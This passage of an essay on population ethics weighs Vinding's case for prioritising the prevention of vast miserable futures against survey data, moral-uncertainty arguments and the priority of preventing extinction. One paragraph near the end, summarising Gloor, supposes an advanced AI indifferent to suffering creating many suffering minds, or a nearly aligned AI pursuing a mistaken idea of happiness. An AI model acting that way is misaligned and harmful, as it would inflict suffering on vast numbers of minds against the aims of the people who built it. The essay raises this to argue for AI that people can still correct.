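Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, explain why the first problem arises. Our choices leave a great many beings unaffected, including past people and animals and perhaps distant aliens. Tarsney and Thomas prove that as this background population grows, variable-value views come to agree with a critical-level view, on which each new life contributes its welfare minus a fixed amount, in this case the background population's average welfare. Suppose that average is 0.5, a happy life has welfare 1 and a miserable life has welfare −1. A new happy life then contributes 0.5 and a new miserable life −1.5. Misery therefore weighs three times as much as happiness, but Vinding's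 argument requires that ratio to grow with the number of lives, and here it is the same at every scale.

The size of the background population needed is less certain. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the background population is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population, but they draw practical conclusions about variable-value views more tentatively than about average utilitarianism. The worked model also behaves differently, because it aggregates happy and miserable lives separately. If a hundred billion happy aliens already existed, the asymmetry would be enormous from the start, because a further happy life would be worth less than a ten-thousandth as much as the first, while a miserable life would still count in full.

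A defender can avoid both results by ignoring the background and counting only what humanity adds. But *No Easy Eutopia* points out that such a view can rank one option above another even when the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value.

Separability is the principle that people who exist and fare the same in both of two options make no difference to which option is better. Without it, whether we should create a happy population could depend on how many people lived in the distant past or on planets we will never reach. Many people find this strange, but any view on which happy lives lose value in large numbers implies something like it, because the value of each life then depends on how many others there are.

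In the worked model, a future with a 99% chance of a trillion happy people and a 1% chance of a trillion miserable ones has an expected value of 9.9 − 10, or −0.1, so extinction, at zero, would be slightly better. *No Easy Eutopia* notes that extinction might look worse if aliens would settle our part of the universe once humans were gone and were more likely than we would be to fill it with misery. The result is still awkward for a supposedly popular view, since Greaves and Ord remark that most people intuitively think human extinction would be very bad. OscarD accepted that these were important weaknesses and said they were part of why he favoured the total view.

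### Uncertainty about which view is right

Someone unsure which axiology is correct could weigh each by how likely it is to be true. Greaves and Ord study this approach, which they call expected moral value. For each option, you multiply its value on each theory by your credence in that theory and add up the results. They show that as the number of lives at stake grows, the total view or a closely related critical-level view comes to determine which option ranks highest, even for someone who thinks that view very unlikely to be true. This happens because the total view's stakes grow without limit, while the stakes on the rival theories they consider stay bounded.

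Even a small credence in the total view can be decisive, as one of their examples shows. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion new people each century, and the present generation could reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being. The total view supports this sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a view that counts only existing people opposes it, so a credence of about 1% in the total view is enough to tip the balance in favour of the sacrifice.

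In his *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, Vinding objects that Greaves and Ord's analysis leaves out asymmetric views, and that giving them significant weight would probably change the conclusion substantially. He is right about the omission, since Greaves and Ord consider total, average, variable-value and critical-level views, and two that ignore some or all future people, but none that treats future happiness and misery differently. They also argue that a theory can resist their conclusion only if its disagreement with the total view grows without limit as the population does, and they doubt that any serious candidate qualifies. A view that gives misery unlimited disvalue does qualify, provided that a fixed share of future people are miserable.

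The total view can still outweigh the asymmetric view, however. In the earlier example, a future with 1,000,000 billion happy people and 1,000 billion miserable ones has a value of +999,000 on the total view and −990 on the worked model, if both count a miserable life as equally bad. You would need to be about a thousand times more confident in the asymmetric view than in the total view for it to prevail. If a tenth of a population of one trillion were miserable, the values would be +800 and −90, and nine times the confidence would be enough.

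These figures depend on how we compare value between theories. Suppose instead that the difference in value between extinction and the best possible future is the same on every theory. The best future is worth only 10 on the asymmetric view, so −990 becomes −99 on the common scale, while the total view's figure shrinks to just under 1. A credence of about 1% in the asymmetric view would then be enough to make the large mixed future worse than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this way of comparing theories because it would make the weight of an unbounded view depend on the size of the reachable universe. They think it more natural to assume that misery is equally bad on both views, which favours the total view here.

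## What public opinion can justify, and what it would change

Vinding's political argument in his Center for Reducing Suffering essay is that if long-term policy is to represent citizens, it has to reflect their average preference for preventing a huge miserable population over creating a huge happy one.

An argument like this could be used in two ways. It could answer the charge that people who work to prevent worst-case outcomes are forcing an eccentric value on everyone else. For that, it's enough that many people say they share the value when asked. It could also give a government a mandate to spend public money on prevention, but only if voters want the money spent that way. The surveys support the first use fairly well and the second very little.

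### From ratings to a mandate

Participants in the population-size experiment rated civilisations that would never run short of anything, an assumption many voters wouldn't accept. In *The Long-Term Future: An Attitude Survey*, an EA Forum post, 74 of 403 respondents strongly preferred a smaller civilisation to a bigger one, and another 125 were indifferent. The researchers had explicitly ruled out overpopulation and shortages, but the most common reasons those 74 people gave were more resources (25), less crowding (22), overpopulation (10) and environmental issues (8). These reasons are beliefs about what happens when populations grow, and someone who holds them may value additional happy lives a great deal but doubt that the lives would stay happy.

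Voters may also care less about people who live far in the future. Respondents to the same survey were more willing to give equal moral weight to people in faraway countries than to people in the distant future. An astronomically large miserable population could only exist in the distant future. If voters discount it for that reason, they should discount a huge happy population equally, so they would still favour preventing the miserable population over creating the happy one. But both goals would rank even further below hospitals and schools.

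Vinding's point about neglecting people who are suffering now also applies to his own priority, since money spent on preventing misery in a thousand years can't relieve misery today. A direct test would be to give respondents a fixed public budget and ask them to divide it among present needs, preventing extinction, preventing vast miserable populations and creating vast happy ones. The results would also show how many people put nothing into the last two, which can't be seen from an average rating.

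### Althaus's two ratios

Four years before the study came out, its second author made a case for measuring people's population ethics. In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus (2018) argued that two numbers are particularly important for deciding how to shape the long-term future. The N-ratio is how much good someone thinks it takes to outweigh each unit of bad. The E-ratio is how much good they expect the future to contain for each unit of bad. Someone whose N-ratio is higher than their E-ratio expects the future to be bad overall.

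Suppose someone expects the future to contain ten units of good for every unit of bad. That future looks clearly worth having at an N-ratio of 3 or 4, the median answer to the study's default question, but terrible at an N-ratio of 100, the median in the pilot study that asked about pushing a button. A government that took its N-ratio from surveys could therefore reverse its view of that future by changing the wording of one question.

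Althaus, however, wanted to help individuals choose their priorities and to help people with different values cooperate. For example, a participant whose answers implied an N-ratio of a trillion should probably work on reducing s-risks and be wary of projects such as disaster shelters, which might make extinction less likely but s-risks more likely. One commenter objected that this is just ordinary moral philosophy. The reply was that this is true, but that a well-designed questionnaire gets people to do some moral philosophy while they fill it in.

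This use of surveys seems more promising than Vinding's because it doesn't require the public to agree. If a quarter of people have an N-ratio of 1,000 and the rest have one of 2, the average is about 250, which is close to nobody's view. But it's useful to know that both groups exist, since each can support projects that matter a lot to the other while giving up little of what it values itself.

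### Should anyone rely on lay answers?

When the researchers presented their study on the EA Forum, a commenter asked whether philosophers should now move towards the public's views, on the principle that "500 million Elvis fans can't be wrong", but was doubtful. Participants weighed suffering more heavily than happiness, but they also thought it good to create neutral lives and favoured adding unhappy people whenever this raised the average. Even coherent answers might not count for much if they came from people who had never thought about the subject.

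Another commenter replied that philosophers also rely on intuition. In this commenter's examples, one philosopher accepts the total view because the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't strike her as repugnant, another gives up a principle of rational choice because it never seemed important to him, and neither has any further justification. The first commenter agreed that philosophical disagreements all rest on intuitions, but asked what anyone should infer from survey data about them. Caviola and colleagues suggest using the data to identify intuitions that come from biased or unreliable thinking, so that philosophers can discount them. In the thread, the researchers' side also urged caution about basing policy on the public's intuitive reactions.

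Whether the public has expertise doesn't matter much for Vinding's purposes, since voters are entitled to representation on taxes even if they haven't studied economics. Inconsistency is a bigger problem. If people want fewer miserable beings under one wording of a question and more under another, no policy can represent them, and whoever chose the wording would end up making the decision.

People's answers also change with reflection. Caviola and colleagues' participants put more weight on total welfare when told to reflect. If the whole public moved in this direction, it would see a larger miserable population as worse and a larger happy one as better. Preventing worst-case outcomes would then have more support than it does now, but its lead over creating happy people could shrink. Vinding doesn't say whether institutions should represent people's current views or those they would reach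 after deliberation, and the two may differ on how much priority prevention should get.

A commenter on *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* raised a more radical objection, arguing that what people say about unfamiliar trade-offs is much worse evidence than what they choose when they have plenty of experience. In surveys, people say they would take $1,000 over a 15% chance of $1 million, although the gamble is worth $150,000 on average, and $100 now over $140 in a year. Others defended these answers because a person close to a financial emergency may need the $100. The commenter replied that a 40% return is far better than anything on the stock market, and that people who truly thought this way would never save or build a house. Similarly, people may say that no pleasure could justify a risk of agony, but they drive cars, take dangerous jobs and go through labour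 more than once.

The main reply was that these choices concern trade-offs within one life. Someone who loves extreme sports might have an accident so painful that he wishes he had never been born, then return to the sport months later, when the memory has faded. His later choice doesn't settle whether the fun made up for the agony. Even if the fun did make up for it, many people would object to making one person suffer severely so that *someone else* can have fun. Vinding makes the same point in the critique, and adds that the studies MacAskill cites on people's everyday trade-offs don't generally seem to include extreme suffering.

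The first commenter also responded to this, arguing that people look after themselves better than they look after others, as factory farming shows, so the trade-offs they accept for themselves may be more trustworthy. The public doesn't obviously agree with Vinding here either, since the study's participants gave almost the same trade ratios for single lives as for whole populations.

Still, nobody has experience of choosing between futures with billions of miserable people. Experienced choices are some evidence about labour pain and car accidents, and a good reason to distrust the claim that no amount of happiness could justify a minute of agony, but they don't show that people would accept a vast miserable population in exchange for a vaster happy one. If we set aside survey answers on this question, we have hardly any evidence about public opinion.

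### Is the procreation asymmetry a niche view?

Commenters in the same thread disagreed about how many people accept the procreation asymmetry. One, Nuno, thought MacAskill's book could reasonably skip over the asymmetry because it was "a pretty niche position". Another replied that this was like calling non-consequentialism niche.

Nuno then asked what share of randomly chosen Americans would agree with Vinding's wording. Vinding wrote that creating a miserable life has "negative value" but that creating a happy one "does not have positive value", apart from any "instrumental effects and positive roles". Nuno guessed 5% at most, and someone else gave a 50% confidence interval of 30% to 65%. After running a quick online poll of 58 people, Nuno conceded that the other person had been right and withdrew the original remark.

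A poll of 58 people has a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish 5% from 40%, but not for much else. The statement is also long and abstract, and another commenter had pointed out that misreadings and stray clicks alone would probably produce more than 5% agreement.

The result is hard to reconcile with the study, whose participants said adding a happy person made the world better. One commenter suggested those participants might have been thinking of the new person's effects on others, which the poll's wording excludes. But the pattern was the same when the world was otherwise empty. People may agree with the asymmetry as a general principle but depart from it when they judge a particular case.

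The commenters also found it hard to establish what philosophers think. One argued that the many papers on the asymmetry mostly show that it's a good topic for papers. In this commenter's view, philosophers widely think a theory of population ethics should imply the asymmetry, but struggle to find one that does so without causing other problems. The commenter who had argued that the asymmetry is popular accepted that description. Another suspected a selection effect, because philosophers who doubt that outcomes have an objective ranking are unlikely to write many papers on how to rank them.

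Vinding's essay needs only a milder asymmetry that grows with scale, so it would survive even if Nuno's first guess had been correct.

### Extinction is the more important rival

Vinding compares preventing a huge miserable population with creating a huge happy one, but few governments would consider the latter as a goal in itself. The realistic alternative to preventing a miserable future is preventing human extinction. People can want to prevent extinction without caring whether trillions of happy people ever exist, because extinction would kill everyone alive today.

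A post on an Oxford ethics blog, *How important is population ethics* (2014), illustrates this with a choice between saving 100 million people from malaria and averting a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone. With about 7 billion people alive, averting that risk saves 700 million lives on average. It is therefore the better choice even for someone who gives no weight to future generations, and it is also better on the total and average views.

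Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents thought human extinction needs to be prevented. The researchers also asked them to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most thought the difference between the first two was greater than that between the last two. If they had been thinking mainly about the enormous number of people who might live in the future, they should have said the opposite, since humanity can recover from the second but not the third.

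This supports Vinding up to a point, because it suggests that people don't give much weight to vast happy populations. But Schubert and colleagues conclude that one important reason is people's focus on the immediate deaths. When prompted to consider the long-term consequences, more respondents found extinction uniquely bad. Respondents also found it uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future. So the public may seem indifferent to a wonderful future partly because people don't think about it.

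More recent work points the same way. In five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (*Beliefs about the end of humanity*, 2024) found that people consider preventing extinction a societal priority that deserves greatly increased resources, though they don't place it above every other issue. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. Because these studies asked about priorities and resources directly, they are better evidence of a mandate for preventing extinction than anything Vinding cites is for preventing worst-case outcomes.

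People also seem to value humanity's survival for its own sake. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people prefer a humanity of, say, 1 million people at a time lasting 300,000 years to a shorter-lived one with more people alive at once. Someone with this preference can want humanity to last as long as possible without wanting it to be large.

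Some philosophers go much further than the public. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, quotes Jeff McMahan as saying that he and most other theorists consider extinction "the worst of all practically possible events". Anyone who means this literally must think that a vast miserable future is either less bad than extinction or not practically possible.

### What a priority on worst cases would change

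Lukas Gloor, who writes on suffering-focused ethics, has worked out what follows from "downside-focused" views, which in practice prioritise making bad outcomes less likely over making good ones more likely. He imagines that 10% of possible futures look much like the present and another 10% involve misery spread across space. If an ordinary future contains one unit of suffering and a miserable one contains a million, turning every ordinary future into a paradise would remove 0.1 units of expected suffering. Cutting the chance of a miserable future from 10% to 9% would remove 10,000 units.

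It's doubtful whether the popular view is downside-focused in Gloor's sense. He estimates that a view qualifies if it makes reducing extreme suffering perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. When the study asked about extreme happiness and extreme suffering, the average participant required 72% of people to be happy, or only about 2.6 happy people for every unhappy one. The popular view could still reach Gloor's threshold if happy lives lose value as populations grow, but that depends on Vinding's untested extrapolation to astronomical numbers.

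The most controversial implication concerns extinction, which would prevent humans from settling space and possibly filling it with misery. Gloor guesses that a nuclear or biological catastrophe would be 80–93% likely to delay space settlement rather than prevent it, and he thinks a civilisation that had to rebuild would probably handle settlement worse than ours. Preventing such catastrophes therefore has benefits even on a downside-focused view. On balance, though, he considers this work unpromising for people with such views, and possibly harmful by their standards.

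A common reply is that we should keep humanity alive because our descendants will be wiser and can decide whether to settle space. Gloor thinks this argument has some force but is often overrated. If thoughtful and compassionate people end up in control, they will avoid most of the terrible futures anyway. The danger lies mainly in futures where such people never gain control, and keeping our options open does little to prevent those.

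Gloor is more positive about research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An advanced AI that was indifferent to suffering might create huge numbers of suffering minds as a by-product, and alignment could prevent this. But an almost aligned AI could be worse than one with random goals, for example if it tried to create as many happy minds as possible and got the conditions for happiness wrong. He therefore favours "worst-case AI safety", which prioritises methods that are least likely to fail in the worst ways, such as systems that people can still correct after spotting a flaw. He expects alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive on downside-focused views if researchers ignore these dangers, and strongly positive if they take them seriously.

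A representative government couldn't adopt all of Gloor's analysis, because the public also wants to prevent extinction. But Gloor argues that people with downside-focused views should never increase extinction risk, and should look for projects that people with other values also welcome, such as international cooperation, better institutional decision-making and greater concern for non-human minds. If 1% of the people in an otherwise flourishing future would be miserable, nearly everyone can support helping them, while very few would support preventing that future.

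Even MacAskill could agree with much of this. In a comment on Vinding's critique, he pointed out that his book argues the worst possible world is much worse than the best possible world is good.
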